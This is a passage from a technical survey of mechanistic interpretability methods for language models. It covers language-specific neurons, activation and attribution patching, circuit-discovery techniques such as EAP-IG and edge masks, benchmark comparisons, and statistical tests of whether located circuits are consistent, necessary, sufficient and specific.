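The size of an outlier can't distort this score, because the score depends only on whether each activation is above zero. But dividing by the total discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron that is active on 0.4% of French tokens and 0.01% of the others also scores 0.33. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explains that they excluded activation probabilities below the 95th percentile of all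 such values, then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

The name "language-specific" is slightly misleading, because a neuron may count as specific to more than one language. For example, a neuron that is active on 40% of tokens in both French and Spanish, and on 1% in the other two languages, scores about 0.81, which is still well below the maximum. Simpler rules assign far more neurons to several languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares LAPE with a baseline that assigns a neuron to a language if its activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language. The baseline gives large sets that overlap between languages, as expected, because a neuron that is always active is assigned to every language.

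A neuron that is active only on Russian might be detecting Cyrillic letters rather than Russian words or grammar. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which applies LAPE to both neurons and learned features, argues that script matters more than linguistic structure. But script can't account for everything, because Armstrong and colleagues found neurons whose removal harmed Spanish far more than English, and the two languages share nearly all of their alphabet.

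### The fixed percentage

Most of these methods keep a fixed percentage of the units they rank. AlKhamissi et al. and Kryvosheieva et al. keep the top 1% in their main analyses, while *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects between 1% and 5% of neurons by entropy. A fixed percentage always selects some units, even when the model has no specialised parts.

If no unit in Llama-3-8B responded differently to the two conditions, the 131,072 values of $t$ would still vary by chance, roughly following a standard normal distribution. Selecting the top 1% would return 1,310 units with $t$ above about 2.3, and the highest value would probably be between 4 and 5. AlKhamissi and colleagues' localisers for reasoning and for understanding other minds returned full sets in all ten models tested, but in several models removing those sets did no more harm than removing random units.

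A researcher can guard against this by reporting the value of $t$ at the cut-off and comparing it with the value obtained with shuffled labels. If $t$ at the cut-off is 7 with the real labels and 2.3 with shuffled ones, the set contains more than noise. This comparison can't determine how large the set should be.

A significance threshold doesn't determine the size of the network either, because more units in the same model would pass it if the researcher used more stimuli. When the two conditions have equal spread, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives a $t$ of about 0.7 with 10 items per condition (the number of stories in the localiser for understanding other minds), 3.3 with 240, and 6.7 with 1,000.

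The lesion results don't suggest a natural boundary either. As AlKhamissi and colleagues removed 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of units, the mean score over ten models fell to 61.0%, 55.9%, 47.8% and 44.8%. The decline slows at the end, but by then many models are close to chance on BLiMP, so their scores there can't fall much further.

The choice of percentage can also distort comparisons between functions. If two rules depend on exactly the same 50 units in Llama-3-8B, a top-1% search for each rule returns those 50 plus 1,260 others. If the others are chance selections, about 12 of them will appear in both sets. The sets then share about 62 of their 1,310 units, or 5%, so the two rules look almost unrelated.

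Repeating the search at several cut-offs would reveal this, because the overlap in the imagined case rises to 100% when the researcher keeps only the top 50. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their search at 0.5% and 5% and found the same pattern of shared units between grammatical phenomena. They still list the fixed percentage as a limitation, since a function spread thinly over many units could fall below any of these cut-offs.

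## Finding components by their effect on the output

The t-test localiser ranks a unit by how differently it responds to two kinds of input, but a response affects the model's answer only if something later in the model uses it. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, so a localiser for grammatical number would rank it near the top. If that neuron writes along a direction in the residual stream that has no influence on any later head or block, or on the logits of "are" and "is", silencing it would not affect the model's choice between the two verbs. Another neuron's activation might be only 0.2 higher for plural subjects, but if every increase of 1 in its activation adds 3 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", a plural subject raises that difference by 0.6 through this neuron. A ranking by response could easily miss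 it.

To find the second neuron and leave out the first, a researcher has to change each part's activation and measure the effect on the output.

### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching replaces a part's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in the output. For verb agreement, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", and on the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and stores the output of every attention head at every token. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites one head's output with the output stored from the corrupted prompt. The later layers recompute everything from there. Repeating this for each head in turn might give results like these:

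| Head patched | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| A | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| B | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| C | 3.5 | +0.5 |

Head A passes on information that the model uses to choose the verb. Head B has little effect, even if it responds strongly to the difference between "keys" and "key". Head C works against the correct answer, since the preference for "are" grows when this head behaves as it would for a singular subject. The effects of all the heads don't necessarily add up to −5.0, the full difference between the prompts, because later heads depend partly on earlier ones.

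The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run and measuring how much of the preference for "are" returns. The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose that heads D and E both carry the subject's number to the last token, and that either is enough. Corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back the whole preference. If the model needed both heads, corrupting either would destroy the preference, and restoring only one would have no effect.

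Activation patching needs a separate run for every part it tests. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has only 144 attention heads, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges (connections between the model's parts), with the connections into a head's queries, keys and values counted separately. Testing every edge on 500 pairs of prompts would take more than 16 million runs.

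### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $m(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one head's output $a$, with the rest of the clean run's input and weights fixed, and let $a'$ be the head's output on the corrupted prompt. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$m(a') = m(a) + (a'-a)^\top \nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

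The gradient $\nabla m(a)$ lists how fast the logit difference changes as each coordinate of $a$ increases. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a'-a)^\top \nabla m(a).$$

Suppose head A's output had just two coordinates, (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (−1.0, 1.5) on the corrupted one. The difference is (−3.0, 0.5). If the gradient is (0.6, −0.4), the estimate is −1.8 − 0.2 = −2.0, close to the true effect of −2.2.

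The gradients take little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies them during training, computes them for every activation in a single backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every head or neuron on a pair of prompts. For the two neurons described earlier, the scores are −4 × 0 = 0 and −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, so the useful neuron now ranks first. The t-test uses the difference in activation but not the gradient.

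Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select neurons in models of up to 123 billion parameters, where running the model once for each neuron would be impractical. Attribution patching gives only a linear estimate of each neuron's effect, so they then ablated the selected neurons to check that they affected the output.

### Where the gradient is misleading

The estimate is exact if the logit difference is a linear function of the activation. It can fail completely where the function levels off. Let $z$ be the strength of a head's signal that the subject is plural, and suppose that

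$$m(z) = \min(z, 1),$$

so that any signal above 1 makes no further difference. If the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the head has a true effect of 0 − 1 = −1. But the function is flat at $z = 2$, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is −2 × 0 = 0. The head accounts for the whole preference for "are" and gets a score of zero.

Many functions in a transformer level off like this. For example, once nearly all of an attention head's attention is on one token, small changes to the softmax's inputs barely change its output.

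Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for measuring the importance of inputs, averages the gradient along the straight path between the two values:

$$m(z') - m(z) = (z'-z)\int_0^1 m'\big(z' + \alpha(z-z')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

On the path between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the half below $z = 1$ and 0 for the half above it. The average is ½, so the estimate is −2 × ½ = −1, which is the true effect. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −0.8, and more points bring it closer to −1.

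A flat gradient also prevents plain attribution patching from using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched models' output distributions. This measure would be convenient because it needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any task. But on the unpatched clean prompt the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and plain attribution patching would give every part of the model a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out that averaging the gradient along the path avoids this.

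Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in real models by comparing the estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from how later layers reacted to the change, and the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network.

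They correct for this by adding the second-order term from the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass. Results varied by task and model. On a task about names in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when they split the change into five steps and corrected each one. On factual recall in the same model, it fell only from 53.2% to 50.5%, and to 48.7% with five steps. On the names task in the smaller Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

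Adding a second-order term doesn't always correct the estimate. For example, the slope and curvature of $\min(z,1)$ are both zero at $z = 2$, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Taking several smaller steps gives a better estimate because some of them start where the function slopes.

Errors for minimal pairs may be smaller than the largest of these. For factual recall, Zhang and Wang corrupted each prompt by replacing one token with a random one, which will often disturb the model more than changing "keys" to "key" would. For the names task, they swapped one name for another, which is a more natural corruption, and the errors were between 15% and 22%.

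The order of the scores matters more than their exact size for finding a circuit, but the order can also be wrong. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit made of the 20 heads with the highest patching scores would have left it out. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

### Scoring connections

The same calculation applies to the connections between components. Since a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can replace one term and leave the others unchanged. To patch the edge from head A to head F, the researcher gives head F the output of A from the corrupted prompt, while every other component still receives A's output from the clean prompt. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching, which extends this to whole routes through the model.

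Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced the fast version for edges, known as edge attribution patching or EAP. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top \nabla_{v} m,$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The two forward passes and one backward pass supply every term for every edge. Averaged over the tasks they tried, Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits better with these scores than with earlier automated methods, although those methods ran many exact interventions.

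EAP inherits the problem with flat gradients. The 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues therefore combined it with integrated gradients, giving EAP-IG. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_{v} m\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{5}(e - e')\Big).$$

The model processes five input vectors that lie between those for "key" and "keys". No word corresponds to a point two-fifths of the way between them, but the model can process any vector of the right length. The five runs take about five times as much computation as EAP, and they are enough to score all the edges.

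The integral for $\min(z,1)$ was exact because only $z$ moved, and it moved along a straight path. EAP-IG moves the whole input, so every component changes at once and may change along a curve. Its scores are therefore not exact in the same way. A variant blends the activations at each layer in turn, which stays closer to the original idea but takes more computation as the number of layers grows.

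Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025), is another way to handle flat gradients. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing up a network's output among its parts. For an activation function whose value at zero is zero, the coefficient is the function's output divided by its input. For $\min(z,1)$ at $z = 2$, the coefficient is ½. Changing $z$ from 2 to a corrupted value of 0 therefore gives an estimated effect of −2 × ½ = −1, which is correct and requires no averaging. The estimate is correct here because the corrupted value is zero. If the corrupted value were 1, the true effect would be 0 and the estimate would be −½.

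RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On a task about names in GPT-2 Large, its scores for MLP blocks correlated at 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching. Under Li and Subramani's rules, the backward pass treats each head's attention pattern as a constant, so RelP would miss an influence that works only by changing where a later head attends. Li and Subramani also found that RelP's scores agreed only weakly with those of EAP-IG.

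### From a ranking to a circuit

A circuit is a small subgraph that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. In their later comparison of formal and functional tasks, Hanna and colleagues built circuits by ranking edges by absolute score. They used absolute scores to keep edges that work against the correct answer, like those from head C, because the aim was to explain the model's behaviour rather than maximise performance. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reached 85% faithfulness, the share of performance that remains when everything outside the circuit carries its corrupted values.

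In the invented example, the logit difference is −2.0 on the corrupted prompt and 3.0 on the clean one, so closing 85% of the gap means reaching 2.25. The top 100 edges might bring it to −0.5, the top 200 to 1.5 and the top 400 to 2.3, where the researcher stops. Reaching 100% would usually require many more edges that each contribute very little. In the five models that Hanna and colleagues tested, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the edges on average.

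Ranking edges separately can produce a circuit in which a head has high-scoring edges going out but none coming in. Everything that head receives comes from the corrupted prompt, so it can't carry any information about the clean one. The 2024 paper removes such heads, along with those that have no path to the model's output. It also replaces simple ranking with a greedy search, which adds edges one at a time, because this gave more faithful circuits.

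Kisako and colleagues also used EAP-IG and an 85% threshold, but repeated their analysis with the top 2.5% and 5% of edges to check whether their results depended on the cut-off. Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring components or neurons for each example, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit comes from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who used path patching and closely inspected individual heads rather than relying on these fast scores. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is the one about names in the results above.

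The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate-token heads mark the second "John" as a repetition of an earlier word. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Because the heads divide the work this way, the effect of one head depends on others. The S-inhibition heads write little that directly favours "Mary". They affect the output by changing where the name-mover heads attend, an influence that RelP would hide because it holds attention patterns fixed. Wang and colleagues also found backup name-mover heads, which contribute little while the main ones are working and take over when the main ones are ablated. Patching one head at a time in the intact model tends to miss these backup heads, for the same reason it misses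 heads D and E.

### Learning a mask

Instead of scoring the edges separately, a researcher can search for a good set of edges directly. They give each edge a mask value $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and mix its clean and corrupted values accordingly. The input to component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{u}\big[\mu_{uv}\, z_u + (1-\mu_{uv})\, z_u'\big].$$

An edge with $\mu = 1$ works normally, and one with $\mu = 0$ carries only its corrupted value. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the mask to minimise

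$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_{u,v} \mu_{uv}.$$

The first term keeps the output close to that of the full model. The second penalises every edge that stays in the circuit, so a larger $\lambda$ produces a smaller circuit. The mask values must be continuous during training so that gradients exist, but the procedure pushes them towards 0 or 1, and the researcher rounds them at the end.

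Engineers first used masks like this on weights, to make networks smaller. In 2021, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber adapted them to look for modules in trained networks. They trained a separate mask over the weights for each function and compared the masks. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies masks to the connections between a transformer's components.

Because the optimiser tests many edges together, it can account for combinations that separate scores ignore, but it can also drop a redundant head. Suppose heads D and E have signals $d$ and $e$, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is $\min(d+e, 1)$. Corrupting the heads one at a time gives both an effect of 0, so both drop out of the ranking. Averaging the gradient while $d$ and $e$ fall together gives each a score of −½, so both stay. A learned mask keeps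 one head and drops the other, because one is enough and keeping the second only adds to the penalty.

The mask has correctly found a smallest sufficient set, but which head it keeps may depend only on the random starting values. This can make comparisons between functions misleading. If two grammatical rules both relied on D and E, one mask might keep D for the first rule and another might keep E for the second. The two rules would then appear to use different parts of the model although they use the same ones. Training each mask again from several starting points would reveal this.

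### How the methods compare

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods like these on the same models and prompts. Its circuit section uses indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

A method that does well at one circuit size may do badly at another, so the benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size, starting at 0.1% of the edges. One of its two scores is the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness. A score of 0 means the circuits behave like the full model at every size, and random circuits score about 0.7. The table gives this score for three combinations of task and model on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method.

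| Method | Work for each pair of prompts | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | One run per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Edges that matter only in combination |
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Effects hidden by a flat gradient |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | About five times EAP | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Some interactions between edges |
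| EAP-IG, blended activations | About five times EAP for every layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Some interactions between edges |
| Attribution patching of whole components | About the same as EAP | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Where a component sends its output |
| Learned edge mask | A training run over many pairs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Redundant edges |
| Random edges | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all tasks and models. Circuits built from whole components scored poorly, partly because including a component also includes all its outgoing edges, so these circuits reach their size limit quickly.

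The weak results for exact patching are surprising, since the fast methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are ablated together. These reasons may not fully explain the results. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at telling the circuit's edges from the rest, while EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81. Guessing should give about 0.5, and noise from a small sample would normally pull the score towards 0.5, not below it.

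The benchmark also includes information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions. It keeps an edge if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next. Its distances for the three columns above are 0.42, 0.69 and 0.60, and for names in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than choosing edges at random. These results justify the extra work of measuring effects on the output.

Later entries improved on these results in some respects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of EAP and both kinds of EAP-IG with those of edge pruning, and started the pruning from EAP-IG scores so that it converged faster. This raised the score for names in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43 on the benchmark's other measure, the area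 under the faithfulness curve. Values above 1 mean that the circuits favor the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out parts that work against it. Such circuits are useful for improving performance but less useful for explaining the model. The distance from the full model stayed at 0.03.

A second team found that an edge's score could be positive on some examples and negative on others. They resampled the data, removed edges whose sign was unstable and chose the rest with a better search. This gave some of the lowest distances in the competition, including 0.01 for names in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. But for the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The third team scored whole paths from input to output and reached a distance of 0.02 for names in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen-2.5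 0.5B.

EAP-IG is therefore still a sensible default for ranking edges, and exact patching is practical for the few that matter most. Time and memory limit the alternatives in larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for each head would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in an 8-billion-parameter model. Their single second-order correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours. Mueller and colleagues could not run the learned mask on their larger models because it needed too much memory.

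## Testing the located set

A search that keeps the top-ranked parts of a model always returns something, so researchers need to check the result. They can test whether different examples lead to the same parts (consistency), whether the model needs those parts to do the task (necessity), whether the parts can do the task without the rest of the model (sufficiency), and whether they matter more to agreement than to other functions (specificity).

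An invented model with 200 components (attention heads and MLP blocks) can illustrate all four. A researcher scores the components on each of 1,000 pairs like "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and keeps those that rank in the top 20 for at least half of the pairs. This leaves 20 components.

### Consistency

The simplest check is to split the pairs into two halves, repeat the search on each and compare the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index:

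$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If each half gives 20 components and the halves share 16, the index is 16/24, or 0.67. Two random sets of 20 would share about two components, for an index of about 0.05. Some papers instead report the fraction of one set that also appears in the other, which is 80% here. For sets of equal size, a shared fraction $p$ corresponds to an index of $p/(2-p)$, so partial overlap gives a higher number as a shared fraction than as an index.

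Split halves show whether the average over many examples is stable. They can't show whether individual examples use the same parts. If the model handled short sentences with one group of heads and long sentences with another, both halves would contain the same mixture and give much the same set. Li and Subramani therefore measure reuse, the average share of each example's own top-scoring parts $C_i$ that belongs to the located set $S$:

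$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

In the invented model, if 15 of the top 20 components for a typical pair are in $S$, reuse is 75%.

Parts can also recur across examples for reasons unrelated to the function, such as a shared sentence template. Li and Subramani found this when they searched the learned features of Gemma 2 2B on the task about names (indirect object identification). Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

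### Necessity

To test necessity, the researcher ablates the set on sentences that the search did not use. Removing any 20 components will do some harm, so they also ablate a random set $R$, drawn from outside $S$ and matched to it in size and in the mix of heads and blocks. Li and Subramani's formula is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)},$$

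where $\mathrm{acc}(X)$ is the model's accuracy with $X$ ablated and $\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)$ is its accuracy when intact. Suppose that the intact model chooses the right verb 96% of the time, and that this falls to 54% without the located set and 90% without the random one. Necessity is then (90 − 54)/96, or 0.375.

The test identifies parts that respond to the contrast but the model doesn't use, since ablating them would do no more harm than ablating a random set. The comparison needs several random sets, which should also match the located set in magnitude if outlier units are a concern.

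### Three kinds of ablation

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the original activation. For example, a unit might have an activation of 11 for plural subjects and 9 for singular ones, and each increase of 1 in its activation might raise the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 1. On a plural sentence, zero ablation changes the activation from 11 to 0 and lowers the logit difference by 11. Mean ablation changes it to 10 and lowers the difference by 1. Counterfactual ablation inserts the value from the singular sentence, 9, and lowers the difference by 2.

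Only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information about grammatical number. Mean ablation removes that information. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the wrong information, so its effect is twice as large as that of mean ablation. Most of the effect of zero ablation comes from removing a constant value of 10 that is unrelated to agreement.

As Hanna and colleagues point out, activations are seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing one can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. This can happen because many models divide the residual stream by its root mean square before each head or block reads it. If one of 100 coordinates is 100 and the others are 1 or −1, the root mean square is about 10, and the division shrinks the small coordinates to about 0.1. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the root mean square to about 1, so the next component receives the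 other coordinates at about ten times their usual size. The model may then fail at every task, including those for which the ablated coordinate carried no information.

Mean ablation is milder, but an average can also be a value that the model never produces. For example, the average output of a head that copies either "Mary" or "John" would be a blend of the two names. Counterfactual ablation uses only values that the model computes, although it combines values from two prompts. It also leaves intact whatever a part does identically on both prompts.

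In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that, for the names task and a year-completion task, counterfactual ablation of the circuit changed the model's performance more than ablating the whole model in the same way. When every part carries its corrupted value, the model gives its normal answer to the corrupted prompt, but a mixture of clean and corrupted values can produce an output even further from the original. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

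Each kind of ablation has its own faults, so a result is more convincing when it holds under two kinds. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, and the resulting drops in accuracy correlated with those from zero ablation at 0.97 for whole components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because other parts of the model can compensate for its loss. In the circuit for names, backup heads do this when the main name-mover heads are ablated. Someone who ablated only the main heads would see a modest drop in performance and might conclude that those heads hardly mattered.

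This can happen even without dedicated backups. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later head reads A's signal and subtracts half of it. Ablating A removes the 2.0, but the later head then no longer subtracts 1.0, so the logit difference falls by only 1.0. Rescaling can have a similar effect. When an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, dividing by its root mean square makes all the remaining contributions larger.

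To measure compensation, a researcher can ablate the part twice, once normally and once with all later components frozen at their clean values. If ablating A lowers performance by 1.0 normally and by 2.0 with the later components frozen, the later components make up for half of the loss. Ablating two redundant heads together also reveals a role that ablating either one alone does not.

### Sufficiency

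A single head that carries the subject's number to the last token may be necessary for agreement, but it can't choose a verb alone. To test whether the located set is enough, the researcher ablates everything else. With counterfactual ablation, the usual score is normalised faithfulness,

$$F(S) = \frac{m_S - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{corrupt}}$ are the full model's logit differences on the two prompts. The remaining term, $m_S$, is the logit difference on the clean prompt when everything outside $S$ carries its corrupted value. If the full model scores 3.0 and −2.0 and the located set gives 2.0, faithfulness is 4.0/5.0, or 80%. This falls short of the 85% that Hanna and colleagues require, so the set is probably missing something. A random set of the same size should score close to zero.

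Backup heads outside the set can't take over in this test, because their activations are fixed at corrupted values. But the test shows sufficiency only in a limited sense, because the rest of the model is still processing "The key on the cabinet" and supplies everything the two prompts share, such as the prediction that a verb comes next.

Faithfulness has no upper limit, so it is not really a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. The score also depends on details of the procedure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied the ablation method in small, reasonable ways and often got significantly different scores for the same circuit.

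On a single example, $F$ can be extreme when its denominator is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured unfaithfulness, the distance of $F$ from 1, using differences in probability. It reached 20 on one agreement sentence, although most sentences from the same template had low values. They traced such extremes to sentences where the full model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the full model's gap is 0.005 and the circuit's gap is 0.105, faithfulness is 21, although the gaps differ by only 0.1.

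A few sentences like this can make the average faithfulness misleading. Suppose a second sentence has gaps of 0.60 for the model and 0.54 for the circuit, so its faithfulness is 0.9. The mean of the two scores is about 11. Dividing the circuit's total gap by the model's total gap gives 0.645/0.605, or 1.07, which is a much fairer description of the circuit.

### Specificity

The set in the invented example passed the necessity test, but the model might need those components for everything. The researcher therefore locates sets for two other functions, addition and recalling capital cities, and ablates each set in turn. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

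| Components ablated | Agreement | Addition | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement set | 42 | 30 | 36 |
| Addition set | 38 | 45 | 33 |
| Capital-cities set | 40 | 31 | 44 |

Li and Subramani compare the entries within a column. If $D_{B,A}$ is the drop on function $A$ when the researcher ablates the set for function $B$, and there are $k$ functions, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$g_A = D_{A,A} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A} D_{B,A}.$$

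For agreement, the gap is 42 − 39 = 3 points, so ablating the agreement set harms agreement only slightly more than ablating the other sets does. Within the agreement row, the difference is larger, 42 − 33 = 9 points, but this may only mean that agreement is more fragile than the other two functions. The 3-point gap avoids that problem because it compares entries within a column, which all test the same function. The column comparison can still mislead if ablating some sets does more damage in general.

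Guessing gives 50% accuracy on agreement, so ablation can lower accuracy by at most about 46 points. All three ablations come close to this limit, so a small gap between them might only mean that they were too severe to reveal a difference. Ablating fewer components would help test this.

### Whole components compared with neurons

Li and Subramani ran the consistency, necessity and specificity tests, but not the sufficiency test, on five models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 2 2B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, the task about names, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They built each set as in the invented example, from the top 10% of components or neurons for each of 1,000 prompts, using both EAP-IG and RelP. They then measured the effects of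 zero ablation on 200 new prompts.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Whole components recur across examples but are barely specific to a task, whereas neurons are more task-specific but seldom recur. Ablating the few neurons that do recur lowers the model's accuracy by about half, beyond the drop from ablating a random set. On the names task, however, ablating them had no effect on accuracy. Necessity was also low for Boolean expressions, but the models were often not far above chance on that task before ablation.

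The low specificity of components is less informative than it looks, because the circuits contain so many of the MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for every addition problem included all 28 MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Removing almost every MLP block would disrupt almost any task, so the specificity gap would be close to zero even if the attention heads were highly specialised. The control for necessity also fails, because a matched random set for Llama-3.2-3B would need 28 MLP blocks outside the circuit and the model has none.

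Results differed slightly for smaller sets. When Li and Subramani selected only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. They also compared pairs of tasks using only the components that appeared in the circuit for every example. Ablating the components that belonged to addition but not to the other task removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. The evidence against specific components is therefore good for most of these tasks, but not for addition.

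The neuron results depend less on the size of the set. Reuse was far lower for neurons than for components at every size, and even with the top 30% of neurons, the specificity gap was 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP. Learned features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, gave results similar to those for neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and the specificity gaps were 28.3% and 29.7% of the intact accuracy. The feature sets were about a tenth the size of the neuron sets.

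The choice of search method had a surprisingly large effect on which components ended up in the circuit. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a mean index of 0.56. The high overlap between tasks arises partly because MLP blocks make up most of the EAP-IG circuits. The two methods may also disagree because they measure different things. In this study, RelP estimated the effect of restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averaged gradients between the two prompts.

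### Formal tests of known circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the claims about circuits into statistical tests, so readers do not have to judge for themselves whether a score is high. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two were in models built to contain a known algorithm, and four had been found in trained transformers, including the circuit for names in GPT-2 small.

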